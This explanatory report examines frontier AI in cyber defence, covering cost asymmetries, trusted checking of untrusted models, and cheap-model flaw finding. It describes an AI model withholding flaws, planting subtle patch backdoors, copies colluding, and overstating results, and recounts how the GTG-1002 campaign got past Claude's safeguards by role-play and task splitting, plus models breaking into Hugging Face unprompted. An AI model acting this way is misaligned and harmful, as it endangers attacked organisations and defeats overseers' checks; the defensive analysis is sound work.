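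Training a model to attack may also make it harder to trust. Withers cites an experiment in which researchers trained models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then encouraged violence and expressed admiration for Hitler in other conversations. The result may not apply to an agent that openly attacks a practice network, because it isn't deceiving its user, but developers would still need to check.

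Even if all of this works, the plan requires frontier-level attackers in only a few well-guarded places. Other defenders would use the patches and the defensive agents. Zhuo and colleagues want those agents to work at machine speed, but they don't show that each one must match the strongest attacker. Their argument supports using frontier models in research and testing more strongly than it supports putting one on every network.

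### The cost of covering everything

Once a company has an ordinary security scanner, running it on another thousand machines costs very little. But when Withers wrote in September 2025, developers were launching their most advanced models at tens of dollars per million output tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Models also did better the longer they ran, with gains continuing for hours. The cost of defending with frontier models therefore grows with the number of systems to protect, while an attacker can choose a few systems and spend heavily on those.

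Suppose a company has $50,000 to check 1,000 systems, or $50 each. An attacker with $5,000 picks ten of them and spends $500 on each. The attacker has a tenth of the company's budget but can examine those ten systems ten times as intensively.

Falling prices help the company, but only with a delay. Withers reports that the price of a given level of capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the company could give all its systems the attacker's $500 search for $50 each a year later. By then the attacker would have a newer model. If the attacker spends *r* times as much per system as the defender, the defender's delay in years is roughly

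log₁₀ *r*.

A defender whom the attacker outspends tenfold is about one year behind, and a hundredfold difference makes the gap about two years. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate and that money is the only obstacle. Even so, a defender who is allowed to buy any model may lag in capability because of cost alone.

Withers presents this as a possibility that depends on how much future AI tools gain from extra computing power. It matters most against well-funded, highly motivated attackers. If the gains level off quickly, defenders will soon be able to afford nearly everything that matters.

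If extra computing keeps revealing more flaws, attackers with frontier models are more dangerous, which gives defenders a reason to want the same models. But that also makes it too expensive to use those models everywhere. A sensible defender would reserve them for the systems whose loss would do the most harm and cover the rest with cheaper tools. Weaker models would therefore do much of the defensive work even if everyone trusted the frontier ones completely.

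Defenders can also share the cost of finding vulnerabilities. One thorough search of a widely used program protects everyone who installs the resulting patch. Withers suggests letting the strongest tools examine critical software before those tools are generally released, which is roughly how Project Glasswing worked. Sharing helps much less with a company's own programs and settings, because nobody else will pay to examine them. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI attackers to start targeting these systems, among others.

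### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) details the largely automated attack that Bengio and colleagues recount. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm testing defences, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

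Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools and wrote software that divided the campaign into small jobs, such as scanning some addresses, testing a password or summarising a result. Each job looked like routine security work. Claude explored the targets, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data, often making several requests a second.

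People still chose the objectives and set rough limits. They also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed access it didn't have and presented public information as important discoveries. An attacker can tolerate such errors, but Irregular says that checking for them slowed the campaign.

The campaign is mixed evidence that defenders need frontier models. The attackers used familiar open-source tools and no unknown techniques, so Claude mainly gave them speed and scale. Good ordinary security should have some chance against familiar tools. However, Irregular argues that individual commands could look to the target like those of a busy engineer, and that the attack becomes clear only over a long sequence of actions. A stronger model would probably be better at recognising such a sequence, but it would still need logs from all the affected systems.

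Anthropic could see the requests because the model ran on its own computers. Irregular warns that attackers could divide the work among several AI companies so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious.

Withers writes that if attacks no longer needed people, defenders could also lose a way to detect and contain them. Human operators usually send commands into the victim's network from outside, and defenders can look for this traffic. After attackers compromised SolarWinds' Orion software, investigators found and redirected the attackers' communications, which helped to reveal the extent of the attack and stop it from spreading. An AI that could make its own decisions inside the network might not need an outside connection. For now, though, a frontier model is probably too large to run unnoticed on most victims' machines, so the attacker would have to contact a model elsewhere or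 use a smaller one.

Defenders shouldn't count on AI attackers continuing to need human help. Ten months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

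## The case for frontier models whose work simpler tools check

The middle view is that defenders need the skill of frontier models but nobody can yet vouch for those models, so defenders should use them for work that is much easier to check than to do. An untrusted frontier model looks for flaws, writes patches or constructs proofs, and the defender accepts only what a simple trusted tool can confirm. This can keep out false reports and some bad patches, but it does little to catch flaws that the model doesn't report.

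### Confirming a flaw with a crash

In languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. AddressSanitizer is an error detector that developers build into a test version of the program. It checks memory accesses as the program runs and stops it with an error report when one is invalid. A defender can therefore require a model to supply an input that triggers each memory flaw it reports, and run the test version with that input on an isolated machine.

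Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic uses frontier models to find flaws and simpler tools to check them. When they sent 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the Firefox browser's developers, all 112 turned out to be real. Checking a flaw is easy even when finding it is hard. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that reviewers and automatic testers had missed since 2010. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 slices, while ordinary video has a handful. Anyone with such a file can confirm the flaw by decoding the file in FFmpeg.

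Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because they are easy to confirm. A web server that shows one customer another customer's records doesn't crash, so a check that looks for crashes can't confirm that kind of flaw.

A correct bug report can also fail a check that relies on crashes. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. One flaw was an arithmetic error that AddressSanitizer doesn't detect, and only one team handled it correctly. Another crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away correct reports. The organisers also sent out 13 static-analysis alerts, of which 8 were real and 5 false. Systems that relied on crashes could confirm a real alert, but they had no grounds to reject a false one just because the program didn't crash.

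### Confirming a patch with tests

The usual check on a patch is that the original trigger no longer works and the program still passes its existing tests. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also removes the patch and confirms that the trigger works again, which shows that the patch, not some other change, stopped the attack. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but the paper doesn't treat this as proof that they were correct.

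*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi et al., 2026) gives an example of what such checks miss. A function in the PHP programming language that produces lists of numbers or letters crashed when asked to count from the number 9.9 to the text "0". The developers' patch makes it return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, while an automatically generated patch makes it return an error. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but the second breaks a legitimate use of the function. Across three repair systems, over 40% of the patches that passed the usual check failed the new tests that developers wrote to accompany their own fixes.

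*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 213 patching tasks. The best three stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but solved only 57 to 59% once the researchers also tried related attacks and compared the program's behaviour with that of a correctly patched version. The agents often added a guard where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake. In one case, a compiler miscounted the arguments to a function, which caused a crash much later. The agent's patch stopped this crash when the program was editing text, but a similar operation on lists still caused an invalid memory access.

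Both teams caught the bad patches by comparing them with a good one they already had, which a defender with a newly discovered flaw lacks. More tests help, but somebody has to check the patches they flag. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for ordinary software bugs. The developers' full set of tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 as suspicious, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

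A patch that passes every automatic check can also introduce a new flaw. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches that two AI agents had written and that had passed every such check. The experts found that 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong. One patch removed an instruction that releases memory, which caused the program to leak memory. Human developers make such mistakes too. *SoK* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective and that 5% introduce new flaws.

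These were presumably honest mistakes, and a misaligned model could hide a flaw much more carefully. Suppose its patch misbehaves only when the input contains one particular eight-byte value. There are 2^64 such values, so a tester trying a million random ones a second would need about 290,000 years on average to find it. A defender therefore shouldn't treat a patch as safe just because it passed ten minutes of random testing. Better testing tools, which look at the comparisons inside a program, might find the flaw quickly, and a careful reader might notice it.

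### Confirming a proof with a small checker

Proofs allow a much stronger check. A developer can state a security property as a theorem, for instance that no input makes a program write outside its own memory. A model then writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules, so the defender doesn't need to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

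The method works even for proofs far too long to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the Lean community confirmed it within days, using several checkers written in different programming languages.

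The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. Under its strictest procedure, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file and gives it to a tool called Comparator along with the model's proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, because Lean code can run harmful commands during the build. It then exports the finished proof, has the kernel check it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the model proved the requested theorem.

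The user still has to trust the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself. Lean's *Comparator* page describes an optional second kernel, written separately so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the other. Even so, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* proposes a bet on whether a flawed proof will one day pass Comparator and fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. It also notes that Lean's designers did not originally build Lean to keep out malicious agents.

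For software, the theorem is probably a weaker point than the checker. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people must still make sure the formal statement matches what they meant. A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. regehr (2026) discusses someone who found real problems in formally verified code by feeding it unexpected inputs, and recalls a very similar experience with a verified compiler about fifteen years earlier.

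### The flaw that nobody reports

Suppose a frontier model finds all ten memory flaws in a program, reports nine and withholds the tenth. Each report comes with an input that crashes the program, so the defender confirms and patches all nine, and the model's record appears perfect to the defender.

An honest model that could find only nine of the flaws would have the same record. The successful checks are equally likely in both cases, so they give the defender no evidence about which model it has or whether there is a tenth flaw. The model's sensitivity was 90%, but the defender can't calculate that without knowing how many flaws there were. Running the nine crash tests again or improving the crash detector wouldn't help.

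A deliberately withheld flaw may be worse than one missed by chance, because a misaligned model could withhold the flaw most useful to an attacker. If the attacker is a copy of the same model, it can probably find that flaw again. The defender might also stop looking because of the nine successes.

Still, the defender has fixed nine real flaws, which helps against every attacker. A weaker trusted model that found five and reported them all would have left five open. Even if the frontier model is hostile, the defender is better off using it than relying on the weaker model alone, provided that the nine patches are sound, the defender keeps looking, and the weaker model would not have found the tenth flaw. This is a good reason to use frontier models to find flaws, but not to believe them when they report that none are left.

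A proof can show that a model hasn't withheld any flaws of the kind it covers. If a checker accepts a proof that no input can cause an invalid memory access, and the proof's assumptions hold, there is no such flaw to withhold. The model can't hide one by leaving out part of the proof, because the checker would reject an incomplete proof. Few programs have such proofs, though, so most defenders have to look for withheld flaws in less reliable ways.

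### Looking for omissions

A defender can add known flaws to a copy of the program and count how many the model reports. The AI Cyber Challenge measured its competitors this way with 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that the models couldn't have memorised them. If a model reports 18 of 20 planted flaws, its sensitivity is about 90%. If it also reports nine real flaws, the program probably had about ten, so the defender has reason to keep looking.

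This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones and that the model can't tell them apart. A misaligned model that recognised the planted flaws could report all 20 and still withhold a real one. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends keeping such test sets secret and changing them regularly. Even then, the model may recognise planted flaws that look artificial, and realistic ones take an expert's time to write.

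Using several models is another way to catch omissions, but only if they don't all miss the same flaws. Ghanem considers software that one model builds, a second defends and a third tests. Let *b* be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given task, and *t* the chance that the tester misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*).

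The covariance is positive if the builder and the tester tend to fail on the same tasks. If each fails on 10% of tasks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are hard, and that each model fails on 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each still fails on 10% of tasks overall, but about 3.3% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. An organisation that assumed the failures were unrelated would underestimate this risk by a factor of more than three.

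Experiments suggest that models share blind spots. Ghanem cites one in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, voting among five versions gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently. Ghanem also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a second frontier model may add less than its test scores suggest.

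These experiments mostly compare models doing the same job. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models fail together when one builds, another defends and a third tests. Buying the models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, so he proposes that the defender compare how often the tester misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A higher miss rate on the builder's flaws would mean that the builder and tester share blind spots.

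Two models may both fail to report a flaw because they share a blind spot or because each deliberately withholds it. Two copies of a misaligned model might withhold the same flaw without communicating. A model from another developer is less likely to have the same goal, even if it shares some blind spots. Static analysis has no goal and fails in different ways from a model, though it finds only the flaws its rules cover.

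People can also review the results, but this takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts needed about one person-week to review each agent's patches, 53 from one agent and 57 from the other. The model fees for producing the patches were about $120 and $222, respectively. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* quotes researchers who judged AI-written patches harmful on balance when no human reviews them, so the time saved by skipping review may not be worth the harm.

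Reviewers can also come to share a model's blind spots. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that it was secure. Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that managers plant known faults in the work to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Neither measure helps reviewers find a flaw that the model didn't report. They would have to search the code again from the beginning, and people had missed the FFmpeg flaw for years.

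### Which jobs are easiest to check

The middle view suits some of a defender's jobs much better than others. This table lists the jobs roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Job | What a simple tool can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a program has a property | Every step of the proof | Whether it is the right property |
| Reporting a memory flaw | That the flaw is real | Whether there are others |
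| Writing a patch | That the original attack fails and the tests pass | Whether related attacks work, or the patch adds a flaw |
| Reconstructing an intrusion | That the logs contain each event the model cites | Whether the model left out or misread other events |
| Dismissing an alert | Very little | Whether there was an attack |
| Cutting off a machine | That the machine is offline | Whether that was necessary |

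Wrongly dismissed alerts are hard to catch because they are omissions. Suppose a model dismisses 10,000 alerts, ten of which came from real attacks. A person who rechecks 200 at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and might not recognise it. Ghanem would let models rank alerts without supervision, provided they are audited, because ranking changes nothing on the network. This seems too permissive for an untrusted model, because if staff have time only for the top of the list, putting a real alert at the bottom has much the same effect as dismissing it.

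Defenders have no time for a careful check before cutting off a machine. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, argues that rapid isolation may be the only dependable stopgap against some AI attacks, and that even this may come too late to save important data. Waiting for a person's approval could therefore do more harm than an occasional mistake. Ghanem would rely on being able to undo the action. Someone decides in advance what the model may do alone, such as blocking an address for a fixed period. The model may isolate a working machine without approval only if the organisation has tested a way to restore it automatically.

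These limits reduce the damage from unnecessary shutdowns, but an untrusted model can also do harm by leaving an intruder connected. A defender can guard against this by letting simpler tools isolate a machine independently of the model, for instance when the machine contacts a decoy system. This works only if the intruder triggers one of those tools.

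## Finding flaws in code with cheap models

Frontier models have found flaws that people and older tools had missed for decades. A defender who doesn't trust those models needs to know whether a cheap model, perhaps small enough to run on the defender's own machines, would have found the same flaws. Researchers and security companies argued about this for much of 2026, mostly over two flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found.

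### What Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described a simple search. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy read each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

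The search found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports by hand and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic published few details and outsiders could examine only a handful.

Two flaws in free operating systems became the test cases. In FreeBSD, code that verifies the identity of network users copied their data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fitted. The flaw was 17 years old and could give an outsider complete control of a machine, but it was a textbook mistake, visible within a single function. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine remotely. It was much subtler, because a missing check became dangerous only in combination with an arithmetic error at extreme values and code that assumed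 a list was never empty.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mythos was also far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws. It wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. Sceptics mostly accepted that Mythos was ahead at this, but doubted that it was so far ahead at finding flaws, which matters more to a defender who only wants to fix them. Anthropic was giving Mythos only to selected organisations, so everyone else had a practical reason to ask how well other models could find flaws.

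### Small models and the right function

Stanislav Fort published the best-known reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the same day. He is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. The system can run on models from many developers, so AISLE benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the flawed FreeBSD function on its own, explained where its input came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs about $0.11 per million tokens.

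The models did much worse on the OpenBSD function. Only GPT-OSS-120b's answer covered the whole flaw, and Kimi K2's came close. The other six answers each missed at least one essential part, and Qwen3 32B's described the code as secure. The prompt also contained a strong hint, an instruction to consider how the code compares numbers that wrap around. That comparison contains the arithmetic error, which is probably the hardest part of the flaw to notice.

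A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. Fort gave six of the models the corrected function three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. These false alarms make the first result much less impressive, since a model that labelled all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight.

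Larger models weren't always better. Fort tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks open to a database attack but discards the attacker's input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b recognised that the program was safe, while GPT-OSS-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. A defender therefore can't rely on size or price to pick a model that does well on every kind of flaw.

### A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel

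A week later, in *System Over Model*, Fort tried to show that cheap models can find flaws without anyone choosing which function they should examine. He wrote a scanner called nano-analyzer that puts every file in a program through three stages. A model first writes a briefing on the file, including where outside input enters. It then looks for flaws using the briefing and worked examples of common memory errors. Finally, it reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and a last review decides whether to keep the finding. The scanner never runs the code.

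He first tested six models on whole files with known flaws. The table gives the number of correct runs.

| Model | Found the Mythos FreeBSD flaw | Ignored it once corrected | Found a newly discovered FreeBSD flaw | Found an OpenSSL flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
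| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b raised a false alarm on the corrected function every time in the first test but never in this one, so the extra stages seem to help. However, this column counts only alarms about that one flaw, so a run that reported five nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file would still pass. Fort also chose the flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because the scanner detected it more reliably than the other OpenSSL flaws AISLE had found, some of which no model detected.

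Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano to scan the roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. He ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old and another flaw that a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed. The model fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests came to less than $100.

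This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find unknown flaws in a mature kernel without being told where to look. We can infer little from it about how efficiently the model does so, because Fort doesn't report how many of the 30 to 40 findings were false, and the several hundred below them may or may not have included real flaws. He also doesn't claim that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

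### Whole files and second attempts

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that neither leading models nor open ones could find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". It also concluded that models work best when conventional tools first narrow the search. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so this second conclusion suits its business, just as Fort's conclusion suits AISLE's.

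Semgrep gave a simple prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, and ran each model eight times, first on the whole file and then on the flawed function alone. With the whole OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 runs, by Qwen, named the right function as the main problem. With the whole FreeBSD file, two runs did, both by GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after naming a different flaw.

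The models did much better on single functions. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Qwen recognised it in seven. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always found part of the flaw, but they missed the arithmetic error in 15 of their 16 runs. Gemini missed the flaw entirely.

Semgrep's headline depends partly on strict marking. To get full marks on the FreeBSD flaw, a model had to state a particular size limit or the exact length of the overflow. None did, though a developer could fix the flaw without either number.

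The two companies' results also conflict less than their conclusions do. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three whole-file runs with Fort's scanner, but in only two of eight with Semgrep's simple prompt. There were few runs, but they suggest that the system around a model makes a real difference. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a replication by another company, Vidoc, in which Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 still failed in all three of Vidoc's runs, so a better system isn't enough for every model.

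clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, reran Fort's scanner on about 50 files of FreeBSD code, including the flawed one. The two open-weight models in this test fit on a single consumer graphics card, and at first both appeared to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that did not exist. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw but was uncertain in two of its three reviews, so the scanner dropped the finding.

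Both failures were mostly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs on that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the review in 11 of 14 repeats.

False alarms were harder to deal with. Of the 30 findings left after Gemma's first scan, only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw that clearbluejar was looking for. An extra stage, in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, cut the 30 findings to 5, which still needed checking by hand but were few enough for someone to read. In separate tests, this stage kept the genuine FreeBSD finding five times out of five.

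### Can spending make up for a weaker model?

If a second attempt helps, a thousand might help much more. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig compares security to cryptocurrency mining, where miners compete by spending computing power. He had seen that Mythos and other models kept making progress on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step intrusion as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens per attempt. If more spending always turns up more flaws, he argues, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. Popular open-source code could benefit because its users can share the cost, but attackers also have more reason to spend money on it.

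Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the programmer who created the Redis database, thinks the comparison is wrong because a miner who keeps guessing will eventually solve the puzzle, while a model that keeps rereading the same code will stop producing new ideas. After that, its intelligence limits what it can find. He says that weak models never understand how the three OpenBSD mistakes combine, however long they run. They may report one of the mistakes, but only because the code resembles a familiar kind of flaw.

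The disagreement is easier to see with some arithmetic. If a model has probability *p* of finding a flaw in one run, the chance that it finds the flaw at least once in *k* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each run, 30 runs will find it about 96% of the time. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a cheap model has a 10% chance per run of finding each of 60 of them but no chance of finding the other 40. One run finds about 6 flaws and 30 runs find about 57. Breunig's picture looks right up to this point, but Sanfilippo's looks right after it, because no amount of spending on more runs will find the other 40.

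If a small model can find a flaw at all, running it many times may be better value than running a large model once. Hacktron's *Why Mythos Doesn’t Matter to Us* gives a hypothetical example in which a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time and a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the cost. For the price of one run of the large model, a defender could run the small one ten times and have a 99.9% chance of finding the flaw, if the runs are independent. Hacktron sells automated scanning, and it accepts that browsers and kernels may need large models.

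A small chance of finding a flaw is hard to distinguish from no chance at all. A model with a 10% chance per run would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so Semgrep's zeros don't prove that its models could never find the flaws. If the chance is 0.1%, a defender needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of success. That might still be affordable with a very cheap model, but someone would also have to sort through the false alarms from all 3,000 runs.

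A theoretical paper, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about repeated sampling in general. Better judging can pick out a correct answer that a weak model has produced, but it can't help if the model never produces one. In the paper's main programming experiment, most of the remaining failures happened because the model never produced a correct answer.

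Tests on real flaws also suggest a limit to what weaker models can find, although none has enough runs to prove it. *VulnGym* (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, and only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, found anything in the hardest group of cases. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus in 1 of 18. Kimi K2 found none, although it proposed the most candidates. All nine attempts at the OpenBSD flaw failed. The paper calls its Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives is for a version from May 2025, so that result probably understates what Claude could do by 2026.

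*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from AISLE, is the largest test of repeated runs by cheap models. It gave ten models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered in eight programs. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.

Results from repeated passes by the same model were correlated, so the formula above overstates the benefit of repetition. Using different models worked better. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by the best single model found 65 for $128. But forty passes by all ten models together found only 84. Nine of the eleven flaws they missed were in programs written in C, the language of most operating-system kernels. The test may also overstate cheap models' ability, because it contains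 only flaws that an AI system had already found.

Sanfilippo's objection matters less for a defender than for an attacker, because a defender can add the missing check in OpenBSD without understanding the whole flaw. But a weak model's warning is useful only if the defender can find it among all the others.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 20 of the 35,000 files in a kernel contain a serious flaw, and that a scanner flags 70% of them, or 14 files. If it also flags 5% of the sound files, it raises about 1,750 false alarms, and less than 1% of its alarms are real. If it flags only 0.1% of the sound files, it raises about 35 false alarms, and 29% of its alarms are real. Flagging all 20 flawed files would add only six to the list, so reducing false alarms does more to make the list worth reading.

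Repeated runs lower the share of real alarms further if the defender keeps every alarm. A cheap model might have a 10% chance per run of flagging each flawed file and a 0.1% chance of flagging each sound one. If a single run flags about 2 flawed files and 35 sound ones, thirty independent runs flag about 19 flawed files and more than 1,000 sound ones. The share of real alarms falls from about 5% to below 2%. The resulting list includes nearly all the flawed files, but few teams would have time to check it.

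A crash test would remove most of the false alarms for memory flaws, but it needs an input that triggers each flaw. Producing that input is harder than noticing a suspicious line, and a cheap model may fail at it even when the flaw is real. The defender would then discard some of the real flaws that repetition had found.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Cisco, tested 27 models and four static analysis tools on 500 real flaws. Each had to name the flawed files in a project, then report nothing when shown the fixed version. The models were told what kind of flaw to look for but not where it was.

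Antares-3B, a small model trained to locate flaws in code, did so almost as well as GPT-5.5. It scored 0.223 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.229, on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right files. But Antares-3B also reported a flaw in 97% of the projects where the flaw had been fixed, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5. The static analysis tools did so in fewer than 9%, though they were much worse at locating flaws. Some of these reports may have been correct, because a fixed project can contain other flaws of the same kind. Still, a small model can locate flaws about as well as a frontier model and be much less useful, and GPT-5.5 also performed poorly in this test.

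### Mythos and curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, also found a Mythos report less reliable than stated. Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of its code. Someone else ran the scan, and Stenberg received the report in May 2026.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also explained about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the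 excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

Stenberg also cautions against reading too much into the comparison. The earlier tools had easier flaws to find, and Mythos may do better on other programs, since curl is among the most thoroughly tested. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which is far more complex, according to Hacktron. Curl may also still have had flaws after the scan, since researchers reported more suspected problems while he was writing.

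Curl's experience is encouraging for defenders without access to Mythos, because the project's persistent use of other tools seems to have left Mythos with little to find. The experience also suggests that defenders should budget for human review whichever model does the searching. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had a false-alarm rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other frontier models on its own products. The rate fell as the models gained more context about the code's environment.

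### Comparisons since June 2026

Most of the spring's tests covered a few famous flaws that researchers already knew how to describe. Later studies compared models on larger sets of flaws, including unknown ones. They also provide evidence about whether weaker models find some flaws that stronger ones miss, a question Caleb Withers raised in 2025.

Cheap models can apparently find flaws that more expensive models miss. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo, which ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three popular software packages. Validation reduced their 446 findings to 121 distinct issues. Only one issue was found by all three models, and 100 were each found by only one model. Mythos found the most issues and cost $303 to run, compared with $22 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 found some issues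 that both of the others missed, but it was the worst at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit.

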